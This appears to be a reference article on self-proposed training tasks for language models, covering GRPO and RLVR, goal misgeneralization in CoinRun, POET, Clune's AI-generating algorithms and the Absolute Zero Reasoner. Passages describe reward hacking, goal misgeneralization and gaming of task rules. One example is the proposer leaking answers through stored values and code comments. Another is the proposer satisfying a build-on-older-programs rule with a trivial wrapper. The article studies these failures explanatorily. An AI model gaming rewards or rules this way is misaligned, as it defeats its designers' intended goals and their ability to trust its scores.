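# Self-proposed training tasks and open-ended curricula for language models

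## Who chooses the tasks when a model is trained by reward

In self-proposed training, a language model writes the exercises it then practises on. Until recently, people chose nearly everything that language models practised on, including school mathematics, programming contests and science questions with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the human-written problems and had one model set new problems and solve them. The idea has roots in evolutionary algorithms such as POET (2019), which generated obstacle courses for simulated walkers. Self-proposed training raises the question of who decides what goals the model learns, which hardly comes up when people choose the exercises.

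Here, a model "wants" whatever its actions reliably aim at, including in situations that training never covered. The word implies nothing about whether the model has feelings.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During pretraining, developers adjust the model's billions of parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until those predictions fit a very large body of mostly human writing. The pretrained model can already answer questions to some extent, because its training text contains questions followed by answers. It also reproduces other patterns from that text. Drawing one token after another from the probabilities produces a complete answer, and repeating the process usually produces a different one.

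Reinforcement learning makes use of that variety. It treats the model as a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the question and the action is the answer. A reward is a number that some procedure assigns to the answer. Thousands of times, training samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring answers less so. The reward only sets the direction and size of each adjustment.

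A score of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy question almost every attempt earns it. Older methods therefore trained a second large model to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average score serves as the yardstick. If the G answers earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of answer i is

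$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. Two brakes apply: a cap on how much any single update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

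Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are right, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, notes that such groups are common even when the grader makes no mistakes. Even with an accurate reward, then, whether the model can learn anything depends on which questions are chosen.

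For chatbots, the score had usually come from a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, replaced that network with a verifier, in this case a program that checks the answer, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program compares a final number with the known solution or tests whether a text meets an explicit constraint. A correct answer earned 10 points and anything else earned nothing.

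*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same approach on a larger scale. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. Each training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that learned from rule-based rewards alone, used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 graded answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. The rules rewarded correct answers in the right format and gave no reward for length or for reconsidering steps. Yet the answers grew longer, the model began to recheck its own steps, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

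A program that verifies answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, but it still misses some errors. *Checking the Checkers* points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

### An average over tasks

Zhao and colleagues write the aim of RLVR as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)\sim D,\;\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,\big[\,r(y,\,y^*)\,\big]$$

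Here θ stands for the parameters and π_θ for the policy they produce; x is a question, y* its reference answer, y the model's answer and r the reward. D is the task distribution, meaning the range of problems and how often each kind appears. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average, here the average reward for the model's answers over many questions drawn from D. Training searches for the parameters that maximize this average.

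Because J is an average, D weights each kind of problem by how often it appears. If nine problems in ten are arithmetic and one in ten is a programming bug, a given gain in arithmetic accuracy raises J nine times as much as the same gain in bug-fixing accuracy. A kind of problem that never appears has no effect on J, however much the designers care about it.

In ordinary RLVR, people fix both D and r. The mixture for *Tulu 3* held 29,946 prompts: 7,473 school word problems, 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 14,973 instructions with checkable constraints, each source with its own checking method. DeepSeek assembled 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles for DeepSeek-R1. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine and the available checkers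 could not grade them, so the limits of r also restricted D.

*DeepSeekMath* divides any training method of this family into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm that uses both to update the model's parameters. Self-proposed training changes the data source. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) accordingly describes Absolute Zero as "effectively RLVR over a proposer-induced task distribution", where the proposer is the model when it writes tasks.

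Once the model writes the tasks, D depends on θ and changes as the model trains. The average reward can then rise because the answers get better or because the tasks get easier. A proposer rewarded only for the solver's success would drift towards trivial tasks, so somebody has to write a separate reward for proposing. In Absolute Zero the researchers wrote it, which means they gave up direct control of D but still set the rule for what makes a task worth setting.

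### Tasks, rewards and goals

Training a model to maximize a reward r does not guarantee that the model's goal is r. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before.

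The task set here is the collection of levels, and the reward is 10 points for the coin. Judging by their behaviour, the agents learned the goal of running to the right. Nobody could have distinguished that goal from the intended one by watching the score during training, since running right always led to the coin. The researchers then varied the levels but kept the reward the same. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it. Whoever picks the levels therefore influences the goal without changing the reward. "Run right" describes the agents' behaviour well but not perfectly, because even agents that had only seen the coin at the far right missed it less often than a policy that could not see coins at all.

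Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. It can happen even if the reward was correct throughout training.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone, so the system need not internally represent or "desire" a goal. It must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting; otherwise the failure is incompetence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why this distinction matters in practice: a better model of the world tends to fix incompetence, but it can make things worse if the system plans towards the wrong goal, because it then plans more effectively.

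Shah and colleagues found that a set of training tasks can mislead an agent in less obvious ways than by always putting a coin in the same place. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent gains a point for an apple and loses one for colliding with a monster. Shields earn nothing, but they destroy monsters on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them, and learned to favour shields. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. Agents did not have this problem when the reward stayed the same and only the training episodes were lengthened to 100 steps.

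Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, produced a comparable result without any reinforcement learning. Researchers showed it ten worked dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?" Every example had included a question to the user, so the examples were as consistent with "ask first, then answer" as with the intended rule.

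Even together, tasks and reward do not always determine which goal a model learns. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the learning system itself. Language models have more room for such preferences because they start reinforcement learning with everything they have learned from human text. Reward can also strengthen tendencies that the reward function does not include. In a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the same reward function made a trait more or less common depending on how the trait happened to correlate with reward.

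Predictions differ about what kind of goal reward training tends to produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three possibilities for powerful systems. They may pursue reward for its own sake, develop a mix of habits tied to particular contexts, or end up with an almost arbitrary long-term aim. All three are compatible with excellent scores in training. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on what motivated it.

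Suppose a coding model comes to believe that its grader prefers one programming style, and adopts it. The model may be serving the grader, or it may have inferred that the user likes that style too. The score alone cannot distinguish these cases, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives models conflicting beliefs about what the grader and the user prefer, and looks at which belief their behaviour follows.

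### What it means for a designer to decide

If the tasks, the reward and the model's existing tendencies all shape the goal, "who decides?" is too coarse a question. A designer controls training by being able to set, foresee and veto what it rewards.

Setting what gets rewarded means writing the rule, as a restaurant owner does by offering waiters a bonus for every dessert they sell. Foreseeing means knowing in advance which behaviour the rule will reward. A teacher who announces a spelling test, for example, can predict that the class will memorize the list instead of reading more. Vetoing means being able to refuse. A swimming coach who lets the team write its own training plan but crosses out a session in an unheated lake has kept a veto.

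These powers do not always go together, and they did not at DeepSeek, even though people had chosen every task. The company fully controlled the reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero but only partly foresaw the results. It hoped that free rein would produce new patterns of reasoning, but it did not specify them, and its researchers describe the model's habit of stopping to reconsider as an "aha moment" for themselves too. The model also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, which the original reward did not discourage. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language and accepted a slight loss of performance. This veto came after the fact and was possible because the mixing was easy to see.

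When a model writes its own tasks, the designer can still set the rules for proposing and solving them and can still stop the run, but has no finished list of problems to read beforehand. This makes it harder to foresee what the model will train on. How useful it is to be able to stop the run then depends on whether anyone inspects the tasks as they appear, and on whether inspection would reveal the bad ones.

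### Which goals can builders produce on purpose?

Who chooses the tasks matters more if capable systems do not arrive at good goals by themselves. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that they need not, because more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and adds that it is a claim about logical possibility and does not make a chosen goal easy to install. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, likewise separates whether an agent with a given goal can exist from whether people could build it. He also mentions that designers may install exactly the goal they wrote down and later discover that it was not the one they wanted, a mishap familiar to programmers.

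Bostrom does allow that outsiders could predict a very intelligent system's behaviour from its makers' intentions, provided the makers can engineer it to stably pursue a goal they choose. CoinRun is a small example where that condition failed, even though the reward was correct and people chose every level. The thesis therefore leaves open the practical question of which goals builders can produce on purpose, and self-proposed training makes that question harder because the learner chooses the levels.

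## Algorithms that invent their own environments: POET and AI-generating algorithms

Programs that set their own tasks are older than language models. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a system that Schmidhuber developed between 1997 and 2002, which had two competing modules. Either module could propose a program as an experiment and bet on its result. If the other accepted the bet by predicting a different result, the system ran the program and moved reward from the loser to the winner, so each module gained by finding experiments that the other would get wrong. Schmidhuber's later method, PowerPlay, replaces the bets with a search for a new task and a change to the problem solver. The old solver must fail at the task, and the changed one must succeed without losing any earlier skill. PowerPlay keeps the first such pair it finds, which favours simple tasks, and then repeats the search.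 *First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) tested the method on a small neural network that moved a simulated eye over a photograph of Lugano. To complete a task, the network had to halt in a particular internal state. In eight hours on a standard PC, it came up with 67 new sequences of eye movements. Those sequences served no outside purpose, and Schmidhuber left open when self-made tasks help with the tasks people care about. He noted that they could even slow the learner down, and that users could steer the system by regularly inserting their own tasks.

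### How POET works

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, took up the idea with obstacle courses. Their algorithm keeps a population of two-dimensional terrains and pairs each one with a simulated two-legged walker. A small neural network controls the walker. It receives 24 readings, ten of them from rangefinders that sense the ground ahead, and drives the motors in the hips and knees. The walker collects a reward at every time step:

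$$r_t = \begin{cases} -100 & \text{if the walker falls} \\ 130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta\text{angle} - 0.00035\,\text{torque} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here Δx is the distance the walker moved forward, Δangle is the change in its body's tilt, and torque is the effort of its motors. An attempt ends when the walker falls, reaches the far end or runs out of time after 2,000 steps. Wang and colleagues count a terrain as solved if the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points, which in their experience means it walks reasonably efficiently.

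POET represents each terrain as a short list of numbers for stump height, gap width, stair height, number of stairs and ground roughness. A random seed fixes the exact layout. POET starts with one flat terrain and one untrained walker, then repeatedly makes terrains, trains walkers and moves walkers between terrains.

POET makes new terrains by randomly changing some of the numbers that define terrains whose walkers score at least 200. A mutation might raise the stumps by 0.2 or widen the gaps by 0.4. This produces up to 512 candidates, each with a copy of its parent's walker. POET then applies what Wang and colleagues call a minimal criterion, discarding every candidate on which that walker scores below 50 or above 300. Below 50, the terrain is probably too hard to learn from, and above 300, the walker has little left to learn from it. GRPO likewise learns nothing from questions at either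 extreme. Because a score of 230 counts as solved, a terrain can enter the population even if a walker can already finish it, as long as the score can still improve.

POET ranks the remaining candidates by novelty, which is the average distance between a candidate's numbers and those of the five nearest terrains that have ever been in the population. Starting with the most novel candidate, it tests every walker in the population on that candidate, gives the candidate a copy of the best one and checks the 50-to-300 limits again. This second check removes terrains that looked hard only because the parent's walker was bad at them. POET adds a few candidates each time and removes the oldest terrains when the population is full (at 20 terrains in the main experiment).

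Each walker trains only on its own terrain. The training method, evolution strategies, makes many slightly altered copies of the walker's network, scores each one and moves the network towards the alterations that did well:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\,\big(R_1\epsilon_1 + R_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + R_n\epsilon_n\big)$$

Here θ again stands for the network's parameters. Copy number i differs from the original by a random change ε_i, scaled by σ, and earns a total reward R_i on the terrain; α sets the size of the update. POET uses n = 512 copies per step. It could use any other reinforcement learning method instead.

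At regular intervals, POET also tests every walker on every other terrain, both as it is and after one training step there. If a walker outscores the one currently paired with a terrain, a copy of it replaces that walker. In one run, the walker on the flat terrain had learned to move forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, a mutation of that terrain added small stumps, and a copy of the walker placed there kept stumbling. Over several hundred iterations, the copy learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, a transfer brought this upright walker back to the flat terrain, where it eventually scored 349. With the same amount of computation but no transfers, the crouching walker reached only 309, because training on flat ground alone had not found the upright gait that earned more reward there.

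POET needed transfer to solve the hardest terrains. Wang and colleagues call a terrain extremely challenging if its stumps, gaps and roughness exceed 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times, respectively, the values in a standard benchmark with the same walker. POET created and solved such terrains in its normal runs but solved none in three runs without transfer.

### Training directly on POET's terrains

To test whether the path POET invented to difficult terrains was necessary, Wang and colleagues took such terrains that POET had made and solved, and trained new walkers on them from scratch with the same reward and training method. They did five runs per terrain, each of up to 16,000 steps, twice the number of steps used in earlier work with this walker.

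| Terrain | Best score in five direct runs | Score needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 | 230 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 | 230 |
| High stumps | 13.6 | 230 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 | 230 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 | 230 |

The walkers learned to go forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle. One of them slowly lowered a foot into the first gap and balanced there until time ran out. A walker loses 100 points for falling, so one that cannot yet clear the gap does better by standing still. POET's own walkers faced the same penalty, but they had learned on gentler terrains first. All the frozen walkers scored below 50, so POET would have rejected these terrains as too hard for them.

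The researchers also tried an ordinary curriculum. It began on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards a chosen terrain that POET had generated, moving on whenever the walker scored 200. This often worked for targets that met one of the three difficulty conditions, but it fell well short on those that met two or three. Unlike POET, the curriculum did not transfer walkers between different terrains.

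These comparisons favour POET somewhat. The targets came from terrains that POET had already solved, so the comparisons are weak evidence of how it would do on a terrain chosen beforehand, and Wang and colleagues accept that it cannot guarantee reaching one. The ordinary curriculum received as many training steps as POET had spent on the target's own line of ancestors, including transfers. This count excludes POET's training on all the other branches, although nobody could have known in advance which branches would matter. A full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The experiments do show that, with the reward held constant, the choice and order of terrains can determine whether a walker jumps gaps or stands in front of them.

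### Enhanced POET

The original POET eventually stopped producing new kinds of environment because it described each one with a list of numbers that could represent only a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The first networks produce flat or sloping ground, and the landscapes become more intricate as mutations add nodes and connections. In principle, such networks can produce any ground profile at any resolution.

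With this encoding, POET could no longer measure novelty by comparing stump heights and gap widths. Enhanced POET instead compares terrains by how the walkers rank on them. It scores all current and archived walkers on each terrain, clips scores that are too low or too high to be informative about learning, and converts the results into ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. Two terrains are far apart if the walkers rank in a different order on each.

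Suppose three walkers rank 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on flat ground. The last one walks with a leg raised, which wastes energy. On a terrain with stumps the raised leg helps, and the ranks reverse to −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The distance between the two terrains is the square root of 1² + 0² + 1², or about 1.41. A hilly terrain that left the original order unchanged would be at distance zero from flat ground, however different it looked. The calculation uses only the rankings, so it could be applied to tasks quite different from walking. On the original terrains, however, the new measure needed about 82% more computation than the hand-made one to reach the same variety and difficulty.

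Enhanced POET also has a stricter test for transfer. A walker from another environment must beat the best of the resident walker's last five scores, both before and after a training step. This cut computation by a fifth without reducing the variety or difficulty of the environments. It also lowered the share of transfer attempts that replaced the resident from about 50% to 22%, which suggests that many transfers in the original POET resulted from lucky scores.

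Progress is hard to measure without a target. Wang and colleagues use ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. It counts terrains that satisfy the minimal criterion against every walker so far, including archived ones, and that the system later solves. This excludes near-copies of old terrains, which some archived walker will find too easy, and impossible terrains, which no walker ever solves. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 because the harder terrains took longer to learn.

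The researchers repeated the direct-training test on 15 terrains taken from the early, middle and late stages of five runs, using both evolution strategies and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They also tried a hand-made curriculum that gradually raised the terrain from flat to full height. These alternatives could solve early terrains but did significantly worse than POET on later ones, and direct training solved none of the late ones. So the result does not depend on one training algorithm.

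POET's walkers learn to cross ground as jagged as a lava field and to brace for a landing after a long drop. Wang and colleagues cite these skills to answer the objection that the system is just a random walk through obstacle courses. This evidence answers the objection well, but it doesn't show that usefulness rises with the ANNECS count, because ANNECS compares terrains only with the abilities of the system's own walkers. The researchers also expect the count to flatten eventually, because this walker can physically cross only a limited number of obstacle courses.

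POET also did not produce a walker that could handle every terrain. When 80 walkers were tested on one another's terrains, most did well only on their own and similar ones, and struggled even with many older terrains. Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021), in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, found something similar when they used POET with walkers whose leg sizes could evolve. POET produced more varied bodies than two hand-made training schemes did, but the walkers that coped best with many unfamiliar terrains came from a hand-made scheme that rotated quickly through flat ground, pits, rough ground, stumps and stairs. An invented curriculum can thus reach more difficult terrains than a hand-made one but produce less general ability.

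### Why environments are the third pillar

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, puts POET into a much larger plan. Clune, one of POET's two senior researchers, contrasts two routes to general AI, meaning AI about as smart as people or smarter. On the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then work out how to combine them. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which learns as much of this as possible by itself. It rests on three pillars:

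1. **Architectures:** an algorithm searches for the structure of the neural network.
2. **Learning algorithms:** the system learns how to learn, so that it masters each new task faster.
3. **Environments:** the system generates the tasks and worlds to learn from.

Clune's third pillar is generating environments, because the other two still leave people to choose the training tasks. A system needs many tasks to learn how to learn, so automating the learning algorithm shifts researchers' work from designing algorithms to designing task distributions. Clune suggests automating that work too. A human designer would have to know which tasks lead to general intelligence and in what order, and the right order may change with the learner's abilities. In 2019 he considered this pillar the least studied and probably the hardest.

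Clune argues for the plan by noting that learned components have tended to replace hand-designed ones, as happened with visual features in computer vision. He adds that evolution produced intelligence without a designer. This proves that the approach can work in principle, but evolution used an enormous amount of computation. He concedes that it is an open question whether researchers can find shortcuts before the manual route succeeds.

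Self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself, creates a curriculum of ever better opponents. Clune argues that the rest of the environment stays the same, so no amount of playing Go will teach a system to drive or write poetry. He also doubts that generating environments to raise some measure of intelligence would work. Selecting bacteria by IQ test, for example, would fail because they would all score zero, and even a measure that could tell candidates apart might lead the search into a dead end. He prefers an open-ended process that keeps adding problems and solutions, in the hope that general intelligence eventually emerges among the solutions.

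Such a process needs a standard for good environments. Clune calls the choice of reward for the environment generator a wide-open question. His most promising candidate favours environments that are neither too easy nor too hard, and that learners with experience elsewhere master faster than beginners do. The second condition is meant to exclude problems that are difficult in arbitrary ways. Researchers have since tried other standards, including regret and interestingness. POET's generator has no reward and does not learn to produce better terrains. It mutates existing terrains at random and filters the results.

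Clune's plan also goes further than POET by having the algorithm generate the reward function that defines success in each environment. Wang and colleagues describe this as a natural extension of POET and leave it to future work.

### What POET's designers kept

POET is a first test of whether designers still decide what training rewards once an algorithm chooses the tasks. The table shows whether designers or the algorithm determined each part of the original POET, its successor, and the Oslo group's version with evolving bodies.

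| Part | POET | Enhanced POET | Stensby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual terrains | Algorithm | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| Range of possible terrains | Designers: a few kinds of obstacle | Designers: any ground profile a network can draw | Designers: a few kinds of obstacle |
| Measure of novelty | Designers: distance between terrain numbers | Designers: change in the walkers' ranking | Designers: distance between terrain numbers |
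| Limits on difficulty | Designers | Designers | Designers |
| Walker's body | Designers | Designers | Algorithm, within limits |
| Reward for walking | Designers | Designers | Designers |

POET scored the walker by the same formula on every terrain, from the first flat one to the last field of stumps. The parameters that define a terrain don't include the direction of travel or the penalty for falling, so no mutation could change what counted as success. In the earlier CoinRun experiment, the position of the coin determined whether agents could learn the wrong goal. POET could not make a comparable change, because every terrain it could generate rewarded moving forward.

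The formula also influenced which terrains were kept, so the designers still wrote the selection rule even though they no longer chose terrains one at a time. Whether a terrain is kept depends on how many points a walker scores there, and Enhanced POET also uses those points to determine the terrain's novelty. A smaller penalty for falling would therefore have changed both the walkers' behaviour and the set of terrains that passed the filter.

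With POET, Wang and colleagues mostly gave up the ability to predict what would happen. They could predict that successful walkers would move forward and use little energy, but not which terrains would appear or that training on stumps for a while would teach a walker to stand up on flat ground. They see this unpredictability as part of the appeal, since they want algorithms that produce results nobody would have thought to aim for.

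The minimal criterion acts as an automatic veto, but it rejects terrains only for being too easy or too hard. Nobody had to approve them individually, and little was at stake, because the worst outcome was a useless obstacle course. A person could also have understood a terrain by looking at it, which is not true of every generated task. Clune reports on a neural network that learned to produce images for training a second network to recognize handwritten digits. A person would not have recognized the images as digits, yet the second network learned from them four times faster than from real ones. The researchers had still set the goal, since they tested the second network on real digits, but somebody inspecting the images could not have said what they taught.

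Clune asks how to keep generated environments relevant to human concerns, and also worries about the values that such systems might acquire. POET could avoid the question of relevance because its designers had confined it to obstacle courses. One formula could also score every terrain, since distance and effort mean the same thing on any ground. Scoring an attempt at a new mathematics problem, however, requires knowing the answer, so a language model that writes its own problems also needs a way to get the right answers to them.

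## How Absolute Zero makes a model write and solve its own problems

A model that invents a hard problem may well get the answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by having the model write short computer programs in Python. A program and its input together determine an output, so the model can set a problem without knowing the solution, and running the program gives the answer. In their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, one model acts as both the proposer, which writes tasks, and the solver, which attempts them, depending on the prompt.

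### Three questions about one program

One of the programs that came out of training takes a list of numbers, sorts them from smallest to largest, and adds them up with weights. In a list of four, the smallest number counts four times, the next three times, and so on. Slightly condensed, it reads:

```python
def f(elements):
    n = len(elements)
    s = sorted(elements)
    return sum(s[i] * (n - i) for i in range(n))
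```

For the list [3, 1, 4, 2], the result is 1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1 = 20. A program p, an input i and the output o = p(i) form a triplet, and hiding one of the three turns it into a problem.

In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input but not the output. Given the list [1, 2, 2, 3], for example, it has to work out in writing that the program returns 17.

Abduction hides the input. The solver sees the program and its output, 20, and must find a list that produces it. The verifier runs the program on the solver's list and accepts any list that gives 20. That includes the original list, [1, 2, 3, 4], and the one-number list [20], which takes almost no reasoning to find.

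In induction tasks, the solver doesn't see the program. The proposer receives a program from an earlier task and writes several inputs for it (ten in one published example), along with a message to the solver. Python computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, and must write a program that also handles the hidden half, so a program that only lists the visible answers would fail. The message is needed because infinitely many programs fit any handful of examples. For the sorting program, the message stated the entire rule in words, which made the task closer to translation than to inference. The instructions forbid only putting the code itself in the message.

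In its attempt at that induction task, the solver miscalculated the result for [1, 2, 3, 4] as 10, treated the given outputs as possibly wrong, and gave "corrected" values of 13 and 0 for two other lists. It then submitted the correct program. The verifier runs only the final program, so a response like this one receives full reward, and training makes the whole response more probable, including the bad arithmetic.

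### From the seed to the update

The process starts from a single triplet whose program returns its input. According to Zhao and colleagues, the model could have started without it. Before training, the model writes 256 triplets of its own, four for each of the 64 places in a batch.

Each training step then begins with proposals. For deduction and abduction, the model sees six triplets drawn at random from the stock and instructions to write something different. It replies with a program and one input, which have to pass three checks:

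1. The program must run on the input without an error and return something.
2. It must not use any package on a list of banned ones.
3. It must give the same output when Python runs it twice.

The banned packages include tools for starting other processes and reading the computer's settings, which could do damage. The list also covers random numbers, clocks and calendars, which would make a program's output unpredictable, and hashing, which would make an abduction task impossible to solve in practice because the input can't be recovered from the output. Zhao and colleagues give only safety as the reason for the list. To save computation, they run each program only twice to check that it behaves the same way, although two runs cannot prove that it always will.

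Absolute Zero stores every valid task, even if it earns the proposer no reward, and can later use it as an example for new proposals. If a batch contains too few valid tasks, stored ones fill the gaps.

The system scores a proposal by having the solver try the task eight times. The proposer gets nothing if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of attempts that fail, so a task solved twice earns 0.75. If a proposal fails the checks, the proposer loses a full point.

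The solver's reward is simpler:

$$R_{\text{solve}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -0.5 & \text{if it is wrong but in the required format} \\ -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \end{cases}$$

"Right" means equal in value according to Python, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer.

The last stage is the update. GRPO, the method described earlier, compares several answers to the same question. Absolute Zero instead takes one response per task and compares it with the other responses of the same kind. There are three task types and two roles, which makes six kinds, each with its own baseline:

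$$A = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{type, role}}}{\sigma_{\text{type, role}}}$$

Suppose the solver gets 80% of deduction tasks right but only 20% of induction tasks, and always follows the required format. The average reward is then 0.7 for deduction and −0.2 for induction, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for both. A correct deduction has an advantage of +0.5, and a correct induction has an advantage of +2. If the two types shared a baseline, both advantages would be +1. Separate baselines therefore give a correct answer on the harder type four times the weight of one on the easier type.

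Each update trains the same parameters on all six kinds of response, so practice at solving tasks also changes how the model proposes them. With 64 responses of each kind, a step uses 384 graded responses and a full run of 500 steps uses 192,000, not counting the trial attempts that measure difficulty. Unlike the GRPO recipe, the update has no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### The objective

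Zhao and colleagues have the whole procedure maximize an average that, in condensed notation, reads:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z,\;\tau,\;x,\;y^*}\big[\,P_\theta(\tau) + \lambda\,S_\theta(x, y^*)\,\big]$$

Here z is the material that prompts a proposal, which is the examples from the stock. The proposer responds with a proposal τ, which the environment (Python with its checks) turns into a question x and a correct answer y*. P is the reward for the proposal, S is the solver's average reward for its answers to x, and λ sets how much solving counts relative to proposing.

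The proposer and the environment together replace the fixed task distribution D in ordinary RLVR. In the formula, the reward for proposing a task is meant to measure how much the model would improve by practising on it. The implementation only roughly approximates this, because it never measures improvement and instead uses how often the solver currently fails, a proxy that people chose.

### What people wrote

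The model wrote the training problems, but people wrote the rules about which problems were possible and which ones paid:

- **The task types.** Every task is a question about a Python program that always gives the same output for the same input. Zhao and colleagues excluded programs with random behaviour to keep the verifier simple, much as DeepSeek left out proofs that its checkers could not grade.
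- **The prompts.** They present each task as an "I.Q. test", require several steps of reasoning, and suggest material such as trees, graphs, recursion and dynamic programming (solving a problem by storing the answers to smaller ones).
- **The filters.** People picked the banned packages, the two-run test and a ten-second limit on running time.
- **The reward formulas.** These include the penalties for bad format as well as the rewards for useful tasks and right answers.

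The proposer's prompts for abduction and deduction appear to have their difficulty criteria swapped, which looks like a human error. The abduction prompt requires the output to be hard to predict, and the deduction prompt requires the input to be hard to predict.

Zhao and colleagues also had to decide what to do when the loop did something they had not planned. Some of the model's programs stored values outside the main function, and these could give away the answer. For example, a line above the sorting program that read `example = [3, 1, 4, 2]` would solve the abduction task for the number 20. The researchers wrote a procedure that removed such lines, but performance on the self-play tasks dropped, so they chose to leave the lines in. They suggest that the solver still reasons usefully when the answer is in view, and that the proposer could not learn properly when its programs changed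 after it had written them. However, performance on those tasks would also drop if the solver had been reading off answers.

Comments in the code raised a similar problem. The proposer often used them to explain what a function did, which made the solver's work easier. The researchers tried deleting them, but performance fell significantly. They think comments may act as hints that make otherwise impossible tasks solvable. The proposer's reward isn't based directly on comments, but it favours tasks that the solver can sometimes solve, so it could encourage helpful comments.

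A third experiment required new programs to build on the model's older ones, in the hope that difficulty would grow by itself. The model often wrote a new program that just returned the old program's result, which satisfied the requirement without adding difficulty. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a stricter rule could penalize this trick, but they dropped the idea. Rewards for complicated or varied programs made no significant difference either.

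### The results in 2025

Zhao and colleagues mainly trained versions of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but also tried Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The number before "B" in a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters, and "Coder" marks versions with extra pretraining on code. The researchers tested each model on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which were used in the training loop. The overall score is the average of the programming average and the mathematics average.

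| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |

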